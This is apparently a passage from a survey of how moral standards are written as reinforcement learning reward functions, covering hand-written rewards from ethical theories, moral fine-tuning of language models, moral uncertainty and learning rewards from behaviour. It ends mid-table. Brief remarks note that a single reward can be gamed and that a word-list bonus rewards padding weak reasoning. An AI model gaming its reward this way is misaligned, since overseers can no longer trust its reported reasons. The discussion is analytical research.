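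The two functions conflict only if no policy is optimal under both, and whether such a policy exists depends on the environment. If the owner offers a finder's reward of 10, the individual reward for returning the wallet rises from −1 to 9, and the best act for the agent is also the morally best one. In a town where every owner did this, we would never see the two standards diverge. A guarantee of this kind would have resolved Sidgwick's dualism. The independence claim therefore requires only that the functions conflict in some possible environment, which need not be the agent's own.

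Punishment is less useful here than a finder's reward. Suppose the police catch a thief with probability *p* and fine him 20. Keeping the wallet is then worth 5 − 20*p* to the agent, which is negative when *p* is above 0.25. Above that probability, the agent will leave wallets in the street instead of keeping them. It won't return them however likely the police are to catch thieves, because leaving a wallet is worth 0 to it and returning one is worth −1.

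### What the second function is for

A designer who only wants wallets returned needs just one reward function. If it gives 1 for returning a wallet and 0 for anything else, returning the wallet is optimal. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always picks a definite action based only on the current state, there is a reward function that makes it optimal. So if we already know exactly what the agent should do in each state, one reward function is enough to make that behavior optimal.

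We use the moral function, by contrast, to judge whether the behaviour is moral. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with a Pac-Man agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained not to eat ghosts, using one policy for scoring points and another they call constrained. The rewards for the constrained policy combined ordinary game rewards with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this mixture represents neither morality nor the agent's own goal, so we have no basis for calling any policy in the game moral.

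That complaint is fair about the training rewards but seems too strong about the behaviour. We could write a separate function that penalises eating ghosts and use it to assess the finished agent, even though it played no part in training. We could also use a separate moral function to assess an agent that cares only about money and lives in the town with the generous owners. That agent returns every wallet, so its policy is optimal by the moral function. Anyone reluctant to call it moral is probably thinking about its motive, which is not part of a policy.

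### "Cake or Death"

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, describe an agent whose only goal is to maximize a moral reward function it doesn't know. Their first example, "Cake or Death", is a deliberately silly problem from Armstrong (2015). The agent thinks it is equally likely that the ethical act is baking people cakes or killing them. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical. Baking has a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing has a reward of 3 if killing is ethical. Everything else, including asking, has a reward of 0. The companion always answers truthfully.

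| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent's best policy is to ask. Armstrong had worried that such an agent might prefer to stay ignorant. If its goal is an average of the possible moral functions, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, then learning more changes the goal, and the agent may avoid information that would give it a goal it is less able to achieve. Abel and colleagues prevent this by treating the true moral function as a hidden fact about the environment. Learning then changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal, so the agent can't make its task easier by not asking.

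Knoks and Slavkovik like that there is a single true moral function, because it gives moral words something to refer to. But they object that if killing is ethical, killing at once and asking first are both morally optimal, so the agent has learned only one of the moral policies. More seriously, they think the learned policy is moral only incidentally. The agent chose it because it has the highest expected reward, whereas a policy is moral because it maximises the moral reward.

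In the example as given, this distinction makes no difference, because asking first gets the highest available reward whichever function is true. But if the penalty for asking were 0.6, the expected reward for asking would fall to 1.4, less than the 1.5 for killing at once, and the agent would kill three people on an even chance that this is ethical. It would do so because it avoids questions that carry large penalties. Abel and colleagues count this feature as an advantage because the agent would not, for instance, carry out horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are wrong.

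Much of the problem comes from the choice of reward values. Killing three people when baking is ethical has a reward of 0, so it is locally neutral on Knoks and Slavkovik's mapping. If the reward were −100, killing immediately would have an average reward of −48.5, and the agent would give up a good deal of reward to ask first.

The comparison between 1 and 3 is also doubtful. These numbers come from rival moral views, and it isn't clear why killing on one view should be worth three times as much as baking on the other. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* points out that an agent can weight rival moral rewards by how likely each view is and add them up only if the rewards share a scale, and that it is often unclear how to construct one. Dividing the 3 by 10 doesn't change what the pro-killing view recommends. But killing at once is then worth 0.15 and baking at once 0.5, so an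 agent that couldn't ask would bake instead of killing.

Knoks and Slavkovik also find the moral theory in the example very odd. They compare it to an agent that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to kill itself, asks, and then acts on the answer. Few people would call that a sensible way to look after oneself. Abel and colleagues could reply that the agent simply starts out knowing nothing about ethics, and that killing is ethical only in a world it hasn't yet ruled out. Knoks and Slavkovik allow for that reading, but if an agent treats murder and cake as equally likely to be right, how well it behaves will depend entirely on the answers it gets.

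### One number for many moral reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik see a difficulty with their own proposal. Someone choosing between a cigarette and a run has to weigh pleasure against health, which are different kinds of prudential reason. A reward function gives each option one number, as if an option could be good for you in only one way. A moral reward function has the same limitation. Broken promises and physical harm seem to be different kinds of moral consideration, and it is not obvious that we can always add them up.

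When the man let his sick neighbour down to work a well-paid shift, the broken promise might count for −2, the harm to her health for −3, and the help he gave his short-staffed employer for 2, giving a moral reward of −3. That may be the right total, but nobody could tell from it that he owes her an apology for breaking his word as well as for the harm. Knoks and Slavkovik want a moral agent's verdicts to be explained by the reasons behind them, and complain that the best justification agents trained on human feedback can give is that they maximised the reward.

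Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar complaint, adding that a single number can hide trade-offs and lead an agent to game what it measures. The usual remedy is to give morality several reward functions. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest one objective for each value. The man's act would then have the moral reward (−2, −3, 2), which keeps the reasons separate. They caution that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most work uses two to four. Representing the values in Shalom Schwartz's well-known psychological theory of basic human values would take ten objectives.

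The agent still has to choose, so something must turn the list into a ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function could produce the same ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Their theorem extends a result that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group.

Some rankings of policies can't be expressed by a single reward function. For example, a care robot has four free hours and two patients. It can spend all four hours with Ann, spend them all with Ben, or toss a coin to decide. Suppose the fairest policy is the one under which the worse-off patient can expect the most time. Then the coin toss is fairest, because each patient can expect two hours, whereas under the other policies one of them gets nothing. But any single reward function assigns the coin toss the average of the other two policies'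 values. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged, so no choice of rewards will make the robot prefer the coin toss to both alternatives.

How much this matters depends on what morality is like. If all moral considerations trade off at fixed rates, as they do for a utilitarian who counts only happiness, one number is enough to rank policies correctly, though it hides the reasons. If fairness works as it does in the example, or if some duties take strict priority over others, one number can't give the full ranking. It may still give the optimal policy, since Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters which imperfect ones the agent prefers.

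Some researchers would rather not represent morality with numerical rewards. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes adding a separate module to a reinforcement learning agent. The module holds a set of moral reasons and an order of priority among them, and uses these to work out the agent's obligations. An agent deciding whether to wait in front of a bridge or save someone from drowning could then cite a reason for its choice. This is closer than a numerical reward to how philosophers describe moral verdicts. The proposal also shows that someone can accept everything Knoks and Slavkovik say about independence and still deny that the moral standard should be a reward function.

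### Acts beyond duty

Most people think that some good acts go beyond what duty requires. In Skorupski's example, a soldier named Fred would go beyond his duty by falling on a grenade. Knoks and Slavkovik's mapping has trouble accounting for such acts, because if the right act is the one that belongs to the morally optimal policy, anything less than the best is wrong.

The results can be odd, as the wallet example shows. Suppose the owner is poor and the agent has a fourth option, returning the wallet with some of its own money added, which has a moral reward of 3. Returning the wallet untouched still has a reward of 2, but it is no longer optimal, so this ordinary honest act is now wrong. This fits badly with Knoks and Slavkovik's own account of normative words, which lists independence from the available alternatives as one of the features that distinguish "right" from "good".

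We could give both acts a moral reward of 3. Both would then be optimal and so permissible, but the function would no longer show that the gift is better.

A better solution is to keep the different rewards but stop treating only the best act as right. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to do this, although it is about tasks in general, not morality. A designer specifies a set of acceptable policies. In the stricter version, all of these must be optimal. In the looser version, they can differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable policy. In the wallet example, returning the wallet with a gift (3) or without one (2) would be acceptable, while leaving it (0) or keeping it (−4) would not. Duty then requires a moral reward of at least 2, and anything above that is beyond duty.

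The looser version can also express duties that the stricter one can't. Suppose the robot should help a neighbour on Monday or Tuesday and may help on both days. Helping on both days, only on Monday or only on Tuesday is acceptable, but never helping is not. The stricter version requires the three acceptable policies to be equally good. If helping on both days is as good as helping only on Monday, then helping on Tuesday must be worth the same as not helping on Tuesday. By the same reasoning, helping on Monday must be worth the same as not helping on Monday. But then never helping is as good as the rest. Under the looser version, we can give a reward of 1 for each day of help. Ignoring discounting, the acceptable policies total 2, 1 and 1, and never helping totals 0, so a threshold between 0 and 1 separates them.

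This answers the objection to using a reward function for morality, but it also requires a line between what is acceptable and what isn't, which the rewards don't determine. It leaves a practical problem too, because ordinary training pushes the agent towards the highest total reward. An agent trained on moral reward alone would give away its money whenever it found a poor person's wallet. Some utilitarians would welcome that, since they think we are required to do the most good we can. Anyone else needs a way to stop the agent maximising once it has done its duty.

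### Promises, turns and other facts about the past

A reward function can take account of a promise only if the state records it. The same is true of other morally relevant facts about the past, such as whose turn it is to wash the dishes.

Suppose a robot assigns the night shift at a care home to either Ann or Ben, once for Monday and once for Tuesday. It is fair if each works one night and unfair if either works both. The state records only the day. Can we find rewards that make both fair rotas better than both unfair ones?

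We can't, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for choosing Ann and Ben on Monday, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ the rewards for choosing them on Tuesday, with any discount already included. The fair rotas have totals of $a_1 + b_2$ and $b_1 + a_2$, and the unfair ones have totals of $a_1 + a_2$ and $b_1 + b_2$. If each fair rota had a higher total than each unfair one, the two fair totals together would have to exceed the two unfair totals together. But both sums contain the same four numbers:

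$$(a_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + a_2) = (a_1 + a_2) + (b_1 + b_2)$$

The rota has the same structure as an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in which an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. No reward that depends only on the agent's position and action makes these four policies better than all the others. Abel and colleagues prove that such failures exist for all three kinds of task they study: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, and rankings of sequences of states and actions.

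We can still train a fair robot despite these results. If we rewarded it for choosing Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, it would learn that rota. But the reward function would then rank the reverse rota, which is just as fair, as the worst of the four. The robot would behave as we wanted, but the reward function would misrepresent why that behaviour was right, which is a serious defect in a function meant to be the standard for judging other policies.

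The easiest repair is to add facts about the past to the state. If the state records who worked on Monday, a penalty for choosing the same person again expresses fairness exactly. But tracking ten yes-or-no facts about the past can multiply the number of states by 1,024, and the agent has to learn what to do in all of them. Designers also have to know in advance which facts about the past will matter morally.

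Other moral judgements depend on what an agent could have done. We might tell a robot always to leave itself a way back to where it started, so that its mistakes can be undone. Skalse and Abate call tasks like this modal, and prove that a single reward function of the usual kind typically can't express them. Much of ordinary morality looks modal. For example, we often want to know whether somebody who agreed to something was free to refuse.

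Inexpressible tasks also occur among randomly generated ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible. More were expressible under the looser version than under the stricter one, and fewer when the acceptable policies were very different from one another. Moral standards are not random sets of policies, so these proportions are weak evidence about morality. The algorithm used for checking is more useful. Given a finite environment and a list of acceptable policies, it efficiently finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

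They prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. This matters for Knoks and Slavkovik's proposal because a moral standard is supposed to apply wherever the agent goes, and the independence claim compares the two standards across possible environments. Designers may therefore have to write a new moral reward function when the agent moves to another environment, even if their moral views stay the same.

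## Moral rewards written down from ethical theories

Writing a moral reward function means turning an ethical theory into a rule that assigns numbers to moves. Tennant and colleagues did this for the Prisoner's Dilemma and two similar games, drawing on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Deontology judges acts by whether they comply with duties or norms, and virtue ethics judges them by traits of character such as fairness and kindness. The games contain only moves and payoffs, so the researchers had to express each theory in terms of one or the other.

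### The formulas

The utilitarian reward is the agent's payoff plus the other player's, with payoffs standing in for well-being. The deontological reward is based on a single norm, which is not to defect against someone who cooperated in the previous round. An agent that breaks this norm gets a reward of −ξ, and every other move gets 0. Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5, about as large as the biggest payoff in any of the games.

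They wrote two rewards for virtue ethics. The kindness reward is 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The equality reward depends on how close the two payoffs are:

$$1 - \frac{|R_M - R_O|}{R_M + R_O}$$

Here $R_M$ is the agent's payoff and $R_O$ is the other player's. If both players get the same payoff, the reward is 1. If the agent gets 4 and the other player gets 1, the difference is 3 and the sum is 5, so the reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

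The table gives the value of each reward for the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the payoffs from the first section. The deontological reward needs two columns because it depends on what the other player did last time.

| Agent, other player | Selfish payoff | Utilitarian | Deontological, other cooperated last round | Deontological, other defected last round | Equality | Kindness |
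|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperates, defects | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defects, defects | 2 | 4 | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a single round, a selfish agent always earns more by defecting. Defecting lowers a utilitarian agent's reward by 1, because cooperating reduces the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. An agent trained on equality does best by matching the other player's move, and mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation. The deontological agent has a reason to cooperate only after the other player has cooperated. Otherwise both moves earn 0, so the norm permits either.

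Tennant and colleagues let every type of agent learn against every other type, repeating each pairing 100 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents cooperated with every opponent, so the selfish agent exploited them in every run. The deontological agent's reward did not require it to cooperate with an opponent who always defects, since it would have earned the same 0 by defecting back.

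The equality agent was less cooperative. Two equality agents both ended up defecting in half of the runs, and an equality agent exploited the other moral types in 15–20% of runs. As a result, agents trained on equality produced less equal payoffs than agents trained on kindness or on the sum of payoffs. Tennant and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation to slow learning, since the equality agent moved towards full cooperation in longer runs. According to the table, two equality agents already earn the highest possible reward when both defect, which may be another cause of their defection.

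They also tried a mixed agent whose reward was half equality and half kindness, with kindness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It behaved almost exactly like the pure kindness agent. With these weights, cooperating earns 1 or 0.7, depending on the other player's move, and defecting earns 0.2 or 0.5, so cooperating always earns more.

The other two games changed the selfish agent's behaviour more than the moral agents'. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where both players do worst if they both defect, two selfish agents cooperated in 21% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, a selfish agent and most moral types cooperated in over 55% of runs. The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents kept cooperating in both games. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff in all three games, so these experiments can't show whether an agent has learned to maximise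 the total or just to cooperate.

### Replacing the payoff or adding to it

In these experiments, the moral reward replaces the game payoff. The kindness agent learns only from its moral reward of 5 or 0, so losing points to a selfish opponent doesn't affect its training. It has no self-interested goal. The utilitarian reward includes the agent's own payoff, but with the same weight as the other player's, so it doesn't add a separate self-interested goal either.

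An agent has both goals only if the moral reward is added to the payoff. Tennant and colleagues did this in a later experiment with language models, giving the agent its game payoff minus a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 and 0 when one player exploits the other. If the other player cooperated last time and does so again, the agent gets 4 − 3 = 1 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player now defects, the agent gets 1 − 3 = −2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. After the other player has defected, there is no penalty, and the agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. In a single round, the agent therefore does best by looking after itself unless that breaks the norm, which is closer to how most people think of duty than the kindness reward is.

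### Mixed populations

Moral agents will probably meet agents unlike themselves. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studies 16 agents that each choose their partners knowing only every other agent's last move. The agents are of nine types: the selfish agent, the four moral ones and four with the moral rewards reversed. For example, the "malicious deontological" agent earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Reversing the rewards took only a change of sign or condition, so this method can be used to write immoral rewards as well as moral ones.

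Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of every other type. Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, in populations with a majority of utilitarian or kindness agents. With a deontological majority it settled at about 60%, even though the deontological agents soon learned to cooperate almost all the time. They kept choosing aggressive partners, who defected against them. Their reward gave them no reason to avoid these partners, because it penalises only an agent's own defections.

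Selfish agents mostly defected in every population, but they defected much less when equality agents were in the majority, cooperating about 40% of the time. With a utilitarian majority, they cooperated only 10% of the time in the second half of training. This may be because equality agents are harder to exploit. Their reward is higher when they match the other player's move, so a selfish agent can't count on them to cooperate while it defects.

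### Training a language model

The agents described so far learned only from the game. A large language model, which is trained on a vast amount of human writing to produce text, starts with some concept of cooperation and cheating, but that may not be enough to make it act morally. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in repeated social dilemmas with an explicit moral context and found that they often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff.

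Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used moral rewards to further train Gemma2-2b-it, an open language model small enough to run on an ordinary device. In each round, the model saw a table of points and both players' previous moves, and had to answer with one of two arbitrary labels, "action1" or "action2". The prompt never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation or defection. It asked which action the model would take to get the highest possible score, so a model trained on a moral reward often had to learn to choose a different action from the one the prompt asked for.

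The researchers trained the model for 1,000 episodes and averaged their results over five runs. The opponent was either a tit-for-tat player or a second copy of the model that was also learning. The researchers tested four rewards: the game payoff, the deontological penalty, the sum of both players' payoffs, and the game payoff combined with the deontological penalty. They also penalized the model by 6 for any answer other than the two permitted labels.

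Against tit for tat, the deontological model soon avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time, and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The model with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often, but it also learned not to defect against a cooperator.

The model trained on the game payoff learned to defect. Tennant and colleagues treat defection as the selfish strategy, but steady cooperation earns more against tit for tat, as it did with the payoffs in the first section. With the payoffs in this experiment, steady cooperation earns 15 points over five rounds and steady defection earns 8. The model seems to have learned to maximise its points in the current round. Defecting was morally bad and also earned it fewer points overall, so against this opponent the experiment compares morality with short-sightedness more than with self-interest.

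The researchers also tested whether a model could unlearn selfish play. They trained it on the game payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. It became more cooperative, but during training it cooperated less than a model that had received moral rewards from the start. When they tested the finished models, the two kinds played similarly. This suggests that an existing model could be corrected instead of replaced, although this one had only 500 episodes of selfish training to unlearn.

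A formula can also shape a model without serving as a reward. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used formulas from economics to generate examples for a model to imitate. The 2025 version of their paper describes two imaginary players in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. One is purely self-interested, and the other, called *homo moralis*, also has moral motives. The researchers calculated each player's best choices and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. This avoids trial and error, but the training examples include only the best choices, not how much worse the alternatives are.

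### Taking the lesson to other games

If a model has learned a moral principle, it should apply the principle to games it hasn't seen. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four such games, with new labels for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The table shows each outcome's total payoff, which is also the utilitarian reward.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
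|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (training) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

They measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model received. The deontological model had very little regret by its own standard in any of the games. The utilitarian model did well in Chicken but worse in the other three games, and worst in Defective Coordination, because it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. Against an opponent that picks each move half the time, cooperating in Defective Coordination produces an average total of 1, while defecting produces 4. The model had learned to cooperate, which was the utilitarian choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it kept cooperating when that was no longer the case.

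Tennant and colleagues conclude that deontological training generalises better, but their comparison favours the deontological reward. Its norm depends only on the players' moves, so the same policy satisfies it perfectly in every game, while the best policy under the utilitarian reward changes with the payoffs. The norm also makes little moral sense in some of the new games. In Defective Coordination, the players get 4 each if both defect and only 1 each if both cooperate. The deontological reward would still penalise an agent for defecting after the other player has cooperated, even though the agent may be trying to lead them both to the better outcome.

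Further tests showed how much the models relied on the form of the question. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the selfish model looked very moral and the moral models looked worse, because each kept choosing the label it had learned to choose. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. When the prompt replaced the table with an everyday choice, between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone, the models' answers were closer to random, though they still tended to match their training.

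More recent work suggests that the choice of game matters a great deal. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that training a language model on purely numerical games reduced its harmful actions in unrelated environments by up to 35%. The games that worked were repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. Two-player games of reciprocity, the type used in the earlier experiments, did not produce this effect. The difficulty of the environment also had to suit the model's ability. A reduction of any size outside the games is stronger evidence of a general disposition than good behaviour in another game.

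### Dilemmas described in words

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a language model on moral dilemmas described in ordinary language rather than with a table of points, which most moral problems lack. They took 680 dilemmas from an existing collection, each with two options that human annotators had disagreed about. For each dilemma, they had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and recorded which option it chose each time.

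These choices became the moral reward. A model being trained to be utilitarian earned 3 for picking the option labelled utilitarian, −1 for the other option and −3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 for each word in its reasoning that appeared on a list of utilitarian terms, up to 2 in total. Because of this cap, a wrong choice can earn at most 1, which is less than the 3 for a right choice with no bonus. But a model that chooses correctly can still earn more by adding listed words to a poor argument.

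An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, for each of the three theories. They used 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed and kept 50 others for testing. The test prompt mentioned no theory, so that the answers would reflect what the model had learned in training. They scored each model by how often its choices matched each theory's labels, then converted the three results into shares that add up to 1.

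| Training | Utilitarian share | Deontological share | Virtue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on a theory | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Virtue | no gain | no gain | 0.586 |

The utilitarian share of 96.4% comes from a conversion that uses an exponential function, which can turn a moderate lead into a very large one, so it does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 96.4% of the time. The results are also each model's best scores on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then declined, so its score at the end of training was lower than the one reported. Still, picking the best scores cannot alone explain a rise as large as the utilitarian model's.

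Virtue training didn't help, and the virtue score fell as it went on. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics and so had little to gain. That can't be the whole explanation, because its starting share of 0.586 was well below the utilitarian model's 0.964. Another possible explanation is that virtue ethics is hard to express as a choice between two options. It concerns a person's character and motives, and a kind person and a vain one may choose the same option.

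The labels are also open to dispute. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who can't fight now but soon will. The label for utilitarianism is to kill him, and the label for the other two theories is to refuse. Many utilitarians would disagree, because armies that kill the wounded cause great suffering, and a rule against it probably saves lives on both sides. The reward trained the model on Claude's reading of utilitarianism, and a different reading would have produced a different utilitarian agent.

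### What the formulas leave out

Writing a formula by hand at least makes such choices visible, which Tennant and colleagues consider an advantage over learning values from people's ratings. For example, anyone can see that their deontological agent has exactly one duty. But the formula can still be wrong, and some problems appear only when the numbers change.

The equality formula divides by the sum of the payoffs, so adding the same amount to every payoff changes the reward. When one player gets 4 and the other gets 1, the reward is 0.4. If we add 100 to every payoff, the gap is still 3 points, but the reward rises to about 0.985 and the agent has almost no incentive to reduce the gap. If both players get 0, as they do when both defect in Chicken, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The formula suits the games it was written for, but a designer would need to rewrite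 it for others.

Another difficulty is that the kindness formula is interchangeable, as a reward function for this game, with a strict duty to cooperate, even though the two are very different ideas in moral philosophy. Such a duty could be written as a reward of 0 for cooperating and −5 for defecting. Every reward would then be exactly 5 lower than under the kindness formula, and over a fixed number of rounds a uniform shift doesn't change how policies rank.

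Theories also differ in what the agent needs to know. Tennant and colleagues point out that their utilitarian reward requires someone to observe or estimate the other player's payoff in every round, while the deontological one requires only a memory of the last move. That makes norms easier to use outside the laboratory, where the agent isn't told everyone's well-being, but it isn't a good reason to think that deontology is true.

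### When the theories disagree

All of these experiments assume an ethical theory. Philosophers have not agreed on one, and a designer who picks utilitarianism commits the agent to it even in cases where most people think it gives the wrong answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman instead propose an agent that divides its confidence between several theories and chooses its actions by a vote among them. Each theory's share of the confidence is called its credence.

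Voting avoids the problem that rival moral rewards may have no common scale. Suppose a care robot has promised to sit with Ann all evening when several other residents start to need help. It can leave at once, find a replacement and then leave, or stay. A utilitarian reward function gives these options 100, 80 and 0, and one based on promises gives them 0, 4 and 5. If we give each theory a credence of one half and average the numbers, the options score 50, 42 and 2.5. The robot leaves Ann at once, mainly because the utilitarian numbers happen to be bigger.

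Variance voting, one of Ecoffet and Lehman's two methods, first puts each theory's values on a common scale by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are.

| Option | Utilitarian | Promises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.93 | −1.39 | −0.23 |
| Find a replacement, then leave | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Stay all evening | −1.39 | 0.93 | −0.23 |

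Now the robot finds a replacement, which is neither theory's first choice but is nearly as good by both standards. Multiplying all the utilitarian numbers by 1,000 would not change the result. The other method, Nash voting, gives each theory a limited number of votes to use over time, which creates an incentive to save them for the decisions that matter most under that theory.

Giving the theories equal footing is a problem when more is at stake under one theory than another. Suppose the robot can only leave or stay. If we rescale the values for this choice alone, each theory gives one option 1 and the other −1, and the robot chooses the option with more credence behind it, whether the other residents need a glass of water or are trapped in a fire. Rescaling over many decisions reduces this problem, because the values in a fire stand out from the theory's usual ones, but the robot's choice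 then depends on which decisions the designer includes.

A designer also needs a source for the credences. A robot whose credences come from a survey of moral philosophers might treat Ann differently from one whose credences come from a survey of the general public.

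## Moral rewards learned from people's conduct and judgements

A designer who can't settle on an ethical theory, or can't turn one into a formula, can have the computer learn a moral reward from people. It can learn from what they do, such as how they drive or shop, or from their judgements about which acts are wrong. The designer then doesn't have to list every way of behaving badly. But people pursue many goals at once, so the computer has to work out which parts of their behaviour relate to morality.

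### Doing what most people do

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted designers to be able to build a shopping robot without having to plan for situations such as lost children and wet floors. They argued that specifying a reward by hand for each decent act would take too long, and that the right act may change with the situation. They assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person is trying to achieve. A robot could then learn how to behave from records of people shopping, jogging or wandering about, even if none of them was doing the robot's job.

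Their method, ethics shaping, adds an extra reward to the reward for the task. For each action in a given state, it compares how likely the agent is to take the action with how likely people are to take it:

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D(s) & \text{if } p_{\text{agent}} > p_{\text{people}} \text{ and } p_{\text{people}} < \tau_n \\ c_p D(s) & \text{if } p_{\text{agent}} < p_{\text{people}} \text{ and } p_{\text{people}} > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

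The first line penalises actions that people almost never take but the agent takes more often. The second rewards actions that people nearly always take but the agent takes less often. The thresholds $\tau_n$ and $\tau_p$ define "almost never" and "nearly always", and $c_n$ and $c_p$ set the size of the penalty and the bonus. $D(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities in that state are from people's.

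Suppose a robot can step over a baby or walk round it. The robot does each half the time, while people walk round 95% of the time. Then $D$ is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 and both constants at 1, the robot loses 0.83 for stepping over the baby and gains 0.83 for walking round it. As the robot behaves more like people, $D$ and the extra reward shrink towards zero.

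Wu and Lin tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 room to fetch some milk, and the room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot gets 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step, and the babies don't affect this reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot can often be considerate without taking longer. With ethics shaping, it learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the simulated people did. In the two driving tasks, the agent hit far fewer injured cats and rescued more elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic. Its driving score was slightly lower in the rescue task because it had to change lanes to reach the stranded people.

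Wu and Lin generated the "human" data from random walks that followed ethical rules, not from real people. The tests therefore show that an agent can recover rules that researchers put into the data, but not that records of real behaviour contain such rules. In the task with the cats, the simulated drivers prioritised avoiding cats over avoiding other cars. An agent that learns from them picks up this priority, whether or not it is justified.

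The assumption about the majority is also doubtful, because the most common behaviour is not always the best. If nearly every driver on a road exceeds the speed limit, ethics shaping rewards the agent for speeding. It would also penalise an agent for being as generous as the very few people who give a kidney to a stranger.

Even if most people behave well, the extra reward can't serve as a moral standard, because it depends on the agent's current policy. A robot that steps over babies half the time loses 0.83 each time it does so, while a robot that does it as rarely as people do loses nothing. This may be a sensible way to train an agent, but a function that represents morality should score the same act in the same situation the same way.

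### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, also started from behaviour, but they learned a reward function that stays fixed while the agent trains. They used Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. Eating a special capsule scares the ghosts for 40 frames, during which the player can eat them for points. The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" to stand for a social or moral norm, which the agent had to learn from examples of play.

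They used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The algorithm assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of four things: dots eaten, whether the player won, ghosts eaten and whether the player lost. It tried sets of weights and, for each set, compared how often each event happened in the demonstrations with how often it would happen under the best policy for those weights.

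These demonstrations were artificial too. The researchers trained a player on the ordinary game rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, then made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. The algorithm learned from 100 demonstrations.

| Event | Game reward | Demonstrator's reward | Learned weight | Learned weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
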